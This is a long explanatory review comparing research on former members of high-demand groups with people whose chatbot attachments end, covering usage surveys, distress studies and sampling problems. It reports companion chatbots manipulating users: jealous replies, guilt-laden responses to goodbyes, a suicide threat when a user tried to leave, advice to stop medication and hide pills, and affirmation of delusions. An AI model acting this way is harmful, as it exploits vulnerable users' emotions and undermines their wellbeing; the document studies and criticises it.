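# What research on recovery after leaving cults suggests about harm after intense chatbot attachment ends

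## What are high-demand groups and chatbot attachments, and how do people leave them?

A high-demand group, which most people would call a cult, asks for extensive commitment from its members and controls much of their lives. A chatbot attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person relies on a chatbot for comfort, security or companionship. Former members of high-demand groups, whether they left or were expelled, often describe grief, an unsettled sense of who they are and trouble trusting others. Some chatbot users describe much the same after an attachment ends.

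Psychologists and sociologists have studied former members of high-demand groups since the 1970s. Research on the end of chatbot attachments is only a few years old, and much of it relies on posts in online forums. Almost no study has compared the two populations directly, so any claim that the two experiences are similar is an inference from separate studies of different kinds of people, done with different methods.

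### High-demand groups and the word "cult"

A researcher writing for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, describes high-demand groups as "socially closed and doctrinally authoritarian". Members of a socially closed group find most of their friends, and often their work and family, inside it. In a doctrinally authoritarian group, leaders decide what is true and treat dissent as a failing. *How to get someone out of a cult* (Newcombe, 2023) gives an example that doesn't look like a church, Twin Flames Universe, which offers online courses on finding a soulmate. Former members say it controlled every aspect of their lives, while the group says such claims distort its aims.

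Most sociologists and historians of religion avoid the word "cult", usually preferring "new religious movement" or "minority religion". Their main objection, according to *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, is that the word stirs up strong negative feelings. It once meant a system of religious veneration, but the first dictionary meaning is now "a religion regarded as unorthodox or spurious". It also tends to evoke a stock story in which con artists brainwash their followers and house them in "compounds". In a 1993 passage quoted in *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading*, the sociologist James T. Richardson argued that scholars who use the term help those who wield it as "a social weapon" against unfamiliar religions, and that scholars should give it up.

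People also disagree about whether members are "brainwashed". This was a popular explanation of why people joined and stayed, especially after 1978, when more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana. Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986) reviewed the sociological research of the following years, including rival theories of why people join. The researcher at CREST regards the term "brainwashing" as widely discredited and adds that most groups have a high turnover. That turnover is hard to reconcile with the idea that members lose the power to choose, but it does not rule out coercion in particular cases. The same researcher considers such coercion real but much rarer than stories of mind control.

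Many clinicians still use the word "cult", partly because a therapist sees one patient at a time and sometimes has to judge whether a group's methods harmed that patient. The International Cultic Studies Association (2015), whose members include clinicians, academics and former members, accepts that the word is fuzzy but argues that "child abuse" and "neurotic" are fuzzy too, and that people still use them precisely enough to understand one another. This seems a fair answer to the objection that "cult" is vague, but a weaker answer to the objection that it is prejudiced. The association also accepts that the label settles little about harm, since a new-age group that is neither manipulative nor authoritarian might still hurt people by recommending a dangerous diet. The term "high-demand group" avoids part of this dispute because it describes what a group asks of its members and leaves open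 whether anyone was harmed.

### Attachment to a chatbot

An attachment to a chatbot need not be harmful either. In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says it can bring benefits, including "a sense of security and support". He thinks the risk is that users become vulnerable to whatever the company decides to do.

The companion is the character or personality that the user cares about, the model is the trained software that produces the companion's words, and the company runs and alters that software. One forum member described a companion as both Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, and "Aiden", the member's husband. A company can replace the model but keep the companion's name and saved conversations, and the user may then feel that somebody else is answering.

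Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, designed for this kind of bond. Replika offers a continuing relationship with one character, and Character.AI offers many characters to talk to or act out stories with. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants, which their makers sell mainly for answering questions, writing and work. People form these bonds with general assistants too. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots. ChatGPT or its maker, OpenAI, came up as the partner's platform in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. About 10% of posts described a bond that grew unintentionally out of practical use, while 6.5% described deliberately looking for a companion.

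These percentages are rough. Replika's users have their own forum, which probably lowers Replika's share in this one. A language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those from a second model. Still, the gap between ChatGPT and the companion apps is too wide for either problem to explain entirely, so a company can acquire attached users without intending to.

### How many people use chatbots this way

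Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, that asked about specific uses. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened about 4,000 adult internet users in the US in May 2026, then questioned the 1,000 who had used AI for any social or emotional purpose. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

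| Population | Use or view of chatbots | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Any use | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults | Companionship | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults online | Any social or emotional use | 27% | Rainie and Husser |
| US adults online | "Somewhat like a friend or confidante" | about 5% | Calculated from Rainie and Husser |
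| US adults online | Romantic chat | about 2% | Calculated from Rainie and Husser |
| Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% | Gault |

The press has cited the 27% figure most widely, and it needs the most careful reading. As Newsday noted, it includes people who wanted entertainment. Within that group, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 20% because of loneliness and 9% for romantic chat. Multiplying shares like these by 27% gives the two smaller figures in the table. The result for "friend or confidante" is close to Pew's 4% for companionship, although the two teams recruited respondents differently and asked different questions. An estimate of 4% to 5% of US adults therefore looks like a reasonable working figure.

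None of these questions measures attachment itself. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University centre behind the May survey, reported on the closest one, which asked how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Some 24% of the social and emotional users (between 6% and 7% of adults online) said they would miss it a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. These users still had access, and they may have misjudged how losing it would feel.

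Younger people use chatbots this way more often. One in five US adults under 30 get emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gallup's 33% is higher, but "companion" can describe many kinds of use. In most countries, the young people were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as either good or poor.

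*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much smaller figure. In an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is a share of messages, while the surveys count people. Someone who asks ChatGPT many questions about spreadsheets and a few about a divorce adds little to the 1.9% but counts fully in the surveys.

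### How people leave high-demand groups

Researchers call the way a person leaves the "mode of exit". Gradual drift is perhaps the least dramatic. Newcombe notes that keeping up outside friendships, jobs or activities may weaken a member's attraction to an increasingly demanding group. Other members leave deliberately, sometimes after suddenly changing their minds when the group does something they consider unethical or a leader's deceit is exposed. Several members may leave together.

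In other cases, someone else causes the departure. A group may expel members for breaking its rules or challenging its leaders, even if they still believe its teaching. Relatives and professionals may also intervene. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American families hired "deprogrammers", who at times held members against their will. Newcombe advises a far gentler approach: staying in touch, asking specific questions about the group, and not telling enthusiastic new members that they have joined a cult, because this usually deepens the divide. A group may also collapse because of a leader's death, a prosecution or a loss of money. The Rajneesh commune in Oregon broke up in 1985 after its leaders faced criminal charges, and its residents had to leave whether or not they had lost their faith.

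Leaving gets harder with time. The CREST researcher describes "exit costs", which combine what members have invested in the group, such as a marriage and a home, and what they gave up for it, such as old friends. Leaving can be partial. Some people who have left the Church of Scientology still practise its founder's techniques, and other former members keep seeing relatives who stayed.

Former members' accounts reflect how they left as well as what happened in the group. The same researcher observes that people tend to describe the group more harshly if they left on bad terms or if the people around them now disapprove of it.

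### How chatbot attachments end

An ending, in the case of a chatbot, is any event that breaks the bond or substantially alters it. There are five main kinds:

- The user quits. One Reddit user described deleting a chatbot app again and again, only to download it each time.
- A company or government bars users below a certain age. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to people under 18 in November 2025.
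- A company changes the model. Replika's users lost erotic role-play in a February 2023 update, and ChatGPT's users met a reportedly colder model, GPT-5, in August 2025.
- The service shuts down, as the companion app Soulmate did in September 2023.
- A belief that the chatbot supported collapses. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He lost the belief after putting it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, the New York Times reported that August.

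People often try to quit more than once. The Reddit user in the first example comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 334 posts and comments by people describing their own addictive use. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse, defined as being unable to cut down. One writer dreamed of relapsing and woke up thinking a streak of days without chatbots was over.

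### Three groups of chatbot users

Some people who go through these endings are attached to a companion chatbot, others use role-play compulsively, and others are leaving an AI-associated delusion, a false, firmly held belief that formed or grew during long exchanges with a chatbot. A finding about one of these groups may not hold for the others.

Shen and colleagues classed 86 entries as "Pseudosocial Companion", in which the writer had formed a strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, often as a partner or close friend. They classed another 125 as "Escapist Roleplay", in which the writer was absorbed in fictional worlds, frequently with many characters and several simultaneous storylines. Some of the role-play writers had a history of daydreaming so heavily that it interfered with daily life. One neglected schoolwork to spend whole days writing prompts and reading about the resulting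 characters. Among entries that mentioned symptoms, trouble managing emotions was more common in companion cases (36%, against 17% in role-play), while preoccupation with the chatbot was more common in role-play cases (66%, against 47% in companion cases).

The two types overlap, so the researchers assigned mixed cases to whichever type seemed primary. They also searched specifically for talk of addiction, and many people with a chatbot companion would not call themselves addicted, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common either type is among users in general.

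Attachment differs from delusion because it does not require a false belief. "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him," wrote one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Someone with an AI-associated delusion may feel no particular affection for the chatbot and treat it as a research assistant or a source of revelation. Psychologists often discuss such cases as "AI psychosis", as in the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), but psychosis is broader and can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Some people are both attached to a chatbot and less in touch with reality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of what they call reality dissociation in 4.6% of the forum posts. Shen and colleagues' remaining type, "Epistemic Rabbit Hole", is a pattern of addictive use, so its 13 entries are not a count of delusions.

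## How alike are a high-demand group and a chatbot relationship?

Whether findings about former cult members apply to chatbot users depends partly on what the two experiences have in common. Psychologists have broken down what abusive groups do into components, which allows a narrower comparison than asking whether a chatbot is like a cult, a question too broad to answer.

Group psychological abuse is sustained manipulation and control of members by a group. Its main components are isolation, control of information, control of daily life, emotional abuse and imposed belief. In *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, Saldaña, Rodríguez Carballeira and colleagues (2017) gave a questionnaire about such abuse to 138 self-identified former members of abusive groups. The answers reflected a single common factor, meaning that people who reported more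 of one kind of abuse tended to report more of the others. The components therefore seem to occur together in these groups, so a chatbot that shows one or two of them is not necessarily a milder version of the same thing.

Nobody seems to have given this scale to chatbot users, so the comparison rests on interviews, chat logs and experiments. Much of the detail comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), for which Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries about romantic relationships with chatbots that began when the participants were 18 to 25. Ten of the relationships were ongoing and six had ended. Thirteen participants also shared chat logs, mostly excerpts they chose themselves. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached some people who had posted publicly about their companions, so the study can show that something happens but not how often.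 *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) has the same design, age range and number of participants. It probably draws on the same interviews, so it should not count as separate support.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and from conversations in which a researcher probed Character.AI's characters. The probing conversations show what the product can produce, which may be worse than what most users see.

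### Comparing the components

**Isolation.** High-demand groups may forbid members from contacting relatives, pull them out of jobs or studies, or move them into shared housing. A chatbot can't enforce such rules, but some chatbots do discourage other relationships. In one chat log that Hiniker and colleagues collected, a chatbot described "ghosting" someone as potentially "a necessary boundary" and drafted a message for ending contact. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion responded jealously to him. The companion still sent notifications to her phone while she was visiting him. Other messages were more mixed. When another participant wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, then reminded her that she would always have it.

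Chatbots may more often displace other people without telling users to avoid them. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a Character.AI user who "had spent the whole summer talking to AI" and regretted getting no closer to a real romance. The same study found that teenagers commonly moved away from the app once they had new social interactions, which a group that controls whom its members meet would try to prevent.

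**Control of information.** A group can restrict what members read and whom they ask, and can redefine words to make criticism hard to express. Chatbot users can still consult search engines, other people and other chatbots, and Allan Brooks lost his mathematical delusion by consulting another chatbot. But the chatbot a user is attached to may not disagree with them. Researchers at King's College London and their colleagues examined 17 reported cases of psychotic thinking linked to chatbots. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, they found that chatbots can mirror users' beliefs and build on them with little or no challenge.

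Some chatbots also give dangerous advice. After a user said she disliked how her psychiatric medication made her feel, a Character.AI chatbot eventually recommended that she stop taking it and hide the pills from her parents. Hiniker and colleagues class this as gaslighting, which seems a stretch, since the chatbot encouraged a doubt she already had. The advice was harmful, but closer to flattery than to a group's control of what its members know.

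**Control of daily life.** This is the weakest match. Groups may direct members' money, work, sleep, diet and sex lives, and check that they comply. One chatbot companion told a participant to change out of a dress before a party, but it could not make her. Companies do take users' time and money. One woman's companion kept starting arguments that used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. Another participant thought $40 was well spent because his companion, which claimed to be autistic too, helped him cope with his family's attitude to his autism.

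Chatbot users also have much of the control in the relationship, whereas few members of a high-demand group can change how their leader behaves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who steer their companions, maintain them and try to recover them after the company changes the platform.

The resemblance is much closer when it comes to emotional abuse. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer. Hiniker and colleagues quote an interviewee who could replace lines like "Don't abandon me" by regenerating the reply, but felt bad doing so.

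In the most serious case, a Character.AI companion insulted a 21-year-old woman and tried to control what she wore. When she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. This frightened her, although she knew it was not a real person, and she is now scared to try another chatbot relationship. The character was based on a figure with a mental illness from a book she did not know, so the threat may have come from the chatbot's role rather than an attempt to keep her on the app. Abusive groups also often humiliate and punish members, but chatbots seem to belittle users far less than they praise them.

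**Imposed belief.** In a high-demand group, the doctrine usually exists before the member joins. With a chatbot, the belief often starts with the user, and the chatbot elaborates on it. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a theoretical preprint, proposes that a chatbot's output works as testimony about the world, and that features such as the chatbot's memory and its manner towards the user affect how much weight it carries. On this view, AI-associated delusions are the extreme end of a spectrum that includes much milder changes in conviction. A chatbot might strengthen almost any belief in this way, whereas a group wants its members to hold particular ones. The claims that companion chatbots make unprompted tend to be about themselves. One told a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study that its existence was "simply the truth".

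### "Microcults" and a former member's checklist

The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026), who works on AI-associated delusions, thinks the parallel goes further than these components suggest. He argues that a person and a chatbot can form a "bubble of two", in which their bond becomes stronger than the person's ties to any wider community of belief. He expects this to produce "microcults". Some would consist of one person and a chatbot that serves as a private oracle and remembers their prayers. Others would form around an influencer who releases a chatbot version of themselves, which each follower would talk to alone.

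Pollak's more original argument is about the scale of coercive control. One leader can flatter and bully only so many disciples, but a chatbot is available at all hours, can draw on everything a user has told it and can hold millions of conversations at once. Outsiders would also find the control harder to notice because there is no visible group. Pollak says much of this is speculation. The argument seems strongest where somebody wants to control the user, such as a guru or an abusive partner. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep people talking, but usually has little interest in what they believe or whom they marry.

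Star Spider came to a similar view after spending roughly seven years in a group of four people, led by a married couple. After leaving, she studied persuasion and coercive relationships. Missildine, in *The Black River*, an article about his podcast interview with her, lists seven parallels that she sees between AI and her group:

- unlimited positive regard, or "love-bombing"
- access to secrets and a sense of wonder
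- companionship without friction
- isolation in one's ideas that leads to physical isolation
- one controlled source of "truth"
- a risk of escalation, including neglected sleep and food, and psychosis
- exploitation of the need for connection and purpose.

Her story shows that a very small group can do great damage, which is a reason not to dismiss the analogy just because a chatbot relationship involves one person. But the checklist fits the beginning of her story much better than the rest. At first the couple made her feel special, which she compares to falling in love. Later they listed her flaws in a PowerPoint presentation, made her perform penance, restricted her food and kept her under constant surveillance. Little of that later treatment appears on the checklist or in the evidence on chatbots. The item about a single source of truth is also a doubtful fit for chatbots, because a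 user can always ask somebody else. The checklist may therefore explain how people become attached better than it explains what happens to them afterwards.

### How products discourage leaving

Leaving a high-demand group is difficult, and some chatbot products also make leaving a little harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye, which clearly signals to the app that the user is about to go. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

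The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Among 200 replies from each app, they found emotional manipulation, such as guilt or the hint of a treat, in 59% from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; with it, the average is about 31%. Because every conversation was new, the apps were not responding to signs of a long attachment.

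De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read similar replies from a fictional app and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The table shows the average results.

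| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
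| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The paper's claim of an increase of "up to 14×" fits the message counts, but it makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply, which hinted at something more, added about 80 seconds to the conversation. It did not make people any keener to quit the app, so it is also the reply companies have least reason to avoid.

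Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. Guilt did not explain the results, but these participants had only just met Jessie. In another experiment, the hint was no more effective after a 15-minute conversation than after a 5-minute one, but this is weak evidence about a relationship of several months.

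The experiments show that these tactics can delay strangers by a minute or so, but not that they stop attached users from quitting. Chen and Hiniker's interviews offer some hints. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, and said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". A man who tried to leave Kindroid said he went back because his companions looked so lifelike when they moved and spoke.

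Character.AI has also used emotional language on people who were deleting their accounts. Shen and colleagues quote its 2025 dialogue, which included the words "You'll lose everything" and listed "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together" alongside saved conversations and posts. *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a Neuroscience News article carrying the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, adds that the pop-up included the words "you sure about this?" Part of this is a reasonable warning, because people should know that deletion will erase their chats, but the line about love gives them no such information. It is unknown how many people changed their minds because of the message.

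It is often hard to tell whether a company intended a particular tactic. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto" users, but chat logs don't show why a chatbot wrote what it did. Hiniker and colleagues accept that future patterns of this kind could emerge unintentionally from training. The deletion message is clearer evidence of intent, since a company chooses to display a fixed dialogue box.

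For this kind of pressure, an abusive partner may be a closer comparison than a group. One participant in the Jessie experiment later wrote on Reddit that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. People who study coercion already study pairs as well as groups. The checklist *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* covers "relationships" and comes with a warning not to treat it as a "cult scale". *Preliminary Taxonomy of Psychological Abuse Strategies* draws on research into partner violence, where someone who wants to dominate a partner often begins with ordinary persuasion and turns to coercion when that fails.

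### What a chatbot relationship usually lacks

A member who leaves a high-demand group can lose friends, relatives, a home and a job at the same time, and those who stay may shun them. Someone who gives up a chatbot usually keeps whatever friends, home and job they had, and has no fellow members who could shun them. This is probably the most important difference when applying research on former members to chatbot users, because some of the former members' suffering may come from losing their community.

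Most companion chatbots also have no human leader with a doctrine, and users don't have to recruit others, work without pay or hand over their savings, though they may pay for a subscription. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion products use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into something to sell. That is a serious criticism, but it describes the exploitation of customers, who owe a company much less than members owe a high-demand group.

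The demands differ too. High-demand groups tend to ask members to change, by confessing faults, giving things up and earning approval, whereas companions mostly approve of users as they are. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she gave up easily, her companion praised her for protecting herself, and she began to trust its judgement more. Approval like this can make someone dependent, but perhaps in a different way from what Spider describes. She came to hate herself and believed only her leaders could help her improve.

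Some cases are exceptions because they involve a community or a human leader. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes an online community whose members regard AI as conscious and as a source of deeper truth. Pollak's later post, *Spiralware*, gives an example with a human leader. In early 2025 the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant introduced his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers to the Architect, a chatbot that told users about their past lives. It began as a free version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature on a streaming service. Grant also leads paid pilgrimages, including one to Stonehenge, and videos of them show participants consulting the Architect on a phone. Grant's following looks more like a new religious movement that uses a chatbot than a private attachment, so research on groups probably applies to it more directly.

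### Does the comparison stigmatise users?

Many people benefit from chatbot companions, and they may reasonably object to comparing their relationships with cults. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study felt lonely while travelling until her companion chatted with her about the place, even though she knew it was making up its memories of being there. Pollak now thinks many of the transformative experiences people have with AI may be benign or valuable. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction argue that there is too little evidence of users suffering bad consequences or struggling to function. Shen and colleagues reply that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people.

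Stigma can also get in the way of research and help. Chen and Hiniker suspect that it influenced who took part in their study and what participants were willing to share. Newcombe advises against telling new members of high-demand groups that they have joined a cult, because doing so usually deepens the divide. This advice may well apply to chatbot users too.

The best reply to the objection is to compare what products do without questioning users' judgement. Someone can value a companion and still resent being made to feel guilty for logging off. This reply works well for a manipulative farewell or a deletion message, but less well for a claim that AI in general resembles a cult, because that claim implies something about everyone who uses AI.

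Spider is wary of simply telling people to leave. In Missildine's article, she asks how ethical it is to expect people to give up a group or chatbot that provides connection and purpose if society offers them nothing better. Her question is a good reason not to rush people out of these relationships, but it does not justify apps making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. None of Flourish's 200 replies contained manipulation, which suggests that an app can offer company without pleading with people to stay.

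## How much distress do former members report, and what causes it?

Former members who take part in research usually report more distress than people who never belonged to a high-demand group, but it is hard to say how much more. Göransson and Holmqvist (2018), in *Is Psychological Distress Among Former Cult Members Related to Psychological Abuse*, summarise a 2000 review by Aronoff, Lynn and Malinoski, which concluded that a substantial minority of former members have trouble adjusting, although current members generally appear well. In the studies available at the time, the share of former members with symptoms ranged from 27% among people who had left without any counselling to 95% among clients of Wellspring, an American treatment centre for former members. Much of this difference may therefore be due to which former members the researchers studied.

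The reviewers also criticised the field for small samples, missing comparison groups and a lack of standardised measures. More recent writing is often less cautious. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) says that many former members report clinically significant symptoms, including anxiety, dissociation and self-destructive tendencies. But it surveyed Italian psychologists, so it adds no new measurements of former members.

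### What the surveys found

Results can differ widely, as surveys from Sweden, the United States and Belgium show. Göransson and Holmqvist studied people who had left Swedish religious movements. Gasde (1997), in *Cult experience*, surveyed former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American movement that teaches reincarnation. Buxant and Saroglou (2007), in *Joining and leaving a new religious movement*, interviewed Belgians who had left a range of groups, from Jehovah's Witnesses to a meditation centre.

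| Study | Former members | Recruitment | Measure of distress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göransson and Holmqvist | 66, including 41 former Jehovah's Witnesses | Mainly the websites of two support organisations | CORE-OM: 34 questions on well-being, symptoms, daily functioning and risk | Average just below the clinical cut-off |
| Gasde | 61, of whom 55 completed the distress measure | Mailing list of a newsletter for former members and families | SCL-90-R: a checklist of 90 items | 49% met the threshold for a likely psychiatric problem |
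| Buxant and Saroglou | 20, of whom 16 returned a questionnaire | Posters, a free newspaper and websites | Interview and a 40-item well-being scale | Current well-being about the same as other Belgians' |

The Swedish former members were more distressed than a comparison group of 229 university students and less distressed than about 1,100 patients receiving therapy in primary care. The students had no known problems and were probably healthier than Swedes in general, although Göransson and Holmqvist sometimes call them the "normal population". The gap between former members and the public may therefore be smaller than the study suggests.

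The most worrying result concerns self-harm. Former members averaged 0.57 on questions about risk to themselves, scored from 0 to 4, and the therapy patients averaged 0.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Former members' answers varied widely, which suggests that many reported no risk and a few reported a lot. The paper's warning that former members may also hurt others rests on an average of only 0.12.

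Gasde's figure of 49% is high, because only about one in ten people in the general population would reach her threshold for overall severity, and somewhat more would qualify through high scores on two particular kinds of symptom. Her respondents had been out of the church for nearly eight years on average, so the shock of leaving does not fully explain their distress. Some, however, had almost no symptoms.

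The Belgian results look much better. Former members averaged 112.6 for current well-being, against 114.3 in the comparison data, and they were more optimistic about the future than other Belgians. With 16 people at most, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among all 20 participants, including those who only gave an interview, four seemed depressed. Göransson and Holmqvist cite this study as evidence of "high levels of psychological distress", which is misleading. The low scores referred to the time before people joined. Participants also described a dip just after leaving, but their current scores were ordinary.

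In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 66 people who had left the Unification Church. Of these, 36% reported serious emotional problems after leaving, and 24% had sought professional help. But after an average of 3.8 years, they had apparently reached a stable adjustment, with general well-being similar to that of people who had never joined.

Critics of such groups have read these results differently. *Cult-Induced Psychopathology* (Ash, 1985) states that the problems "continued for an average of 3.8 years", but that was the average time since leaving, and the problems may have ended much earlier. Ash's stronger objection is that asking people whether they had "serious" problems probably misses many with milder ones.

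### How recruitment can inflate distress

Most of these studies used self-selected samples, made up of people who came forward. These people may be more distressed than former members who did not come forward, which could greatly inflate the level of distress the studies report.

Suppose 1,000 people leave a group and 200 of them are distressed. Half of the distressed people (100) and 5% of the others (40) join a support group. A researcher who surveyed the support group would find that 100 of its 140 members, or 71%, are distressed, although the true rate among everyone who left is 20%. A researcher who reached only the 860 people who didn't join would find a rate of about 12%. An excellent questionnaire and a 100% response rate would not correct either error.

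We can't use this arithmetic to correct the published figures because the real joining rates are unknown. It does suggest that Gasde's 49% is a poor guide to former members in general, since she drew on a newsletter list and 62% of her respondents had at some point belonged to a support group or network. Selection can also make distress look less common than it is. None of Buxant and Saroglou's participants had received counselling, and the researchers suspect that they may have reached the most resilient former members, those able to talk about what happened.

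How studies recruit participants may also hide recovery. Göransson and Holmqvist found no link between distress and years since leaving, and they suggest that how they recruited participants may be one reason. People who recover may stop visiting a support organisation's website. Those who still visit it ten years after leaving a cult would then be the ones who still have problems, even if most people who left at the same time are fine.

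Scheitle and Adamczyk (2010), in *High-cost religion, religious switching, and health*, used data from 1972 to 2006 from the General Social Survey, which questions a broad sample of American adults and was not designed to study leaving groups. People who grew up in strict groups such as the Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses and stayed in them reported better health than people who stayed in other religious traditions. People who left strict groups were more likely to report worse health than people who left other groups.

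Live Science's *Is Religion Good for Your Health?* reports that about 40% of members of strict groups said they were in excellent health, compared with 25% of those who had switched to another religion and 20% of those who had given up religion. Only about 54 people were in the last category, so the 20% represents around 11 people. The survey question was also about general health, a crude proxy for distress. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute former members' difficulties entirely to who volunteers for research. It can't show why they report worse health, and Scheitle points out that poor health might itself lead people to leave.

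### Abuse inside the group

Many clinicians favour the explanation that former members are distressed because the group harmed them. If so, those who experienced more abuse should usually be more distressed after leaving, but studies have found conflicting results.

Göransson and Holmqvist measured abuse with the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, on which former members rate 28 statements about their group. Higher abuse ratings were associated with more distress and accounted for 11% of the differences in distress between people. They concluded that abuse causes former members' distress "to a great extent", which seems too strong, because an association of this size leaves plenty of room for other causes.

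A 1995 dissertation by Winocur-Craig, which Göransson and Holmqvist also describe, similarly found that among 75 former members of different religious groups, those who said their group had controlled more of their lives reported more distress. A related article, *The Individual Cult Experience Index* (Winocur, Whitney and colleagues, 1997), explains that the researchers designed the index around experiences that earlier writing had already associated with distress. Some correlation was therefore to be expected. They tested the index on 76 former members who were seeking support and only 14 who were not.

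Gasde found no statistically significant correlation between abuse ratings and overall distress (-0.16). But almost all her respondents rated the church as highly abusive. On a scale from 28 to 140, where scores above 84 count as abusive, they averaged 129 and the lowest score was 109. This left little variation in the ratings to correlate with distress. Göransson and Holmqvist add that Gasde's respondents all came from one organisation, so their ratings could only reflect different views of the same place, whereas the studies that found a link compared people from different groups.

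Sampling from the newsletter list may also have hidden a link between abuse and distress. Some people probably subscribed because they were distressed, and others because they were angry about how the church had treated them. Subscribers who were not distressed would then often be the angry ones, which would make any link weaker on the list than among former members as a whole. Gasde's null result is therefore weak evidence against the abuse explanation.

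A more basic problem is that distress can affect how people remember abuse. This is somewhat less of a concern in Gasde's data, because even people with hardly any symptoms rated the church as abusive, so their ratings can't simply have been a way to explain their pain.

*An Investigation of a Reputedly Psychologically Abusive Group That Targets College Students* (Langone, 1995) compared 15 former members of the Boston Movement with 23 graduates of a mainstream campus ministry and 19 former Roman Catholics. The former Boston Movement members rated their group as much more abusive and were more distressed on most measures. This suggests that leaving a religious group is not enough to explain the distress, although people in the other two samples probably lost far less when they left.

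### The loss caused by leaving

Distress may also come from what people lose by leaving. Of the 20 Belgians, 14 had a break with family or friends when they left, and four of them left behind a partner who wanted to stay. Participants also said that members pressured them to return, which they regarded as harassment. Göransson and Holmqvist suspect that this kind of loss explains the risk of self-harm in their sample better than abuse does. Most of their participants were former Jehovah's Witnesses, who often lose contact with relatives, and the abuse ratings did not correlate significantly with answers to the self-harm questions.

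If loss is the main cause, distress should usually fade as people rebuild their lives. Gasde's respondents reported less distress the longer they had been out, with a fairly strong correlation of -0.51. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three groups voluntarily. Of these, 40% described some difficulty in the first year, but 89% said they had adjusted within two years, mostly with the help of other people. Galanter's findings fit this pattern too. The pattern doesn't establish that loss is the main cause, though, because people also recover from abuse.

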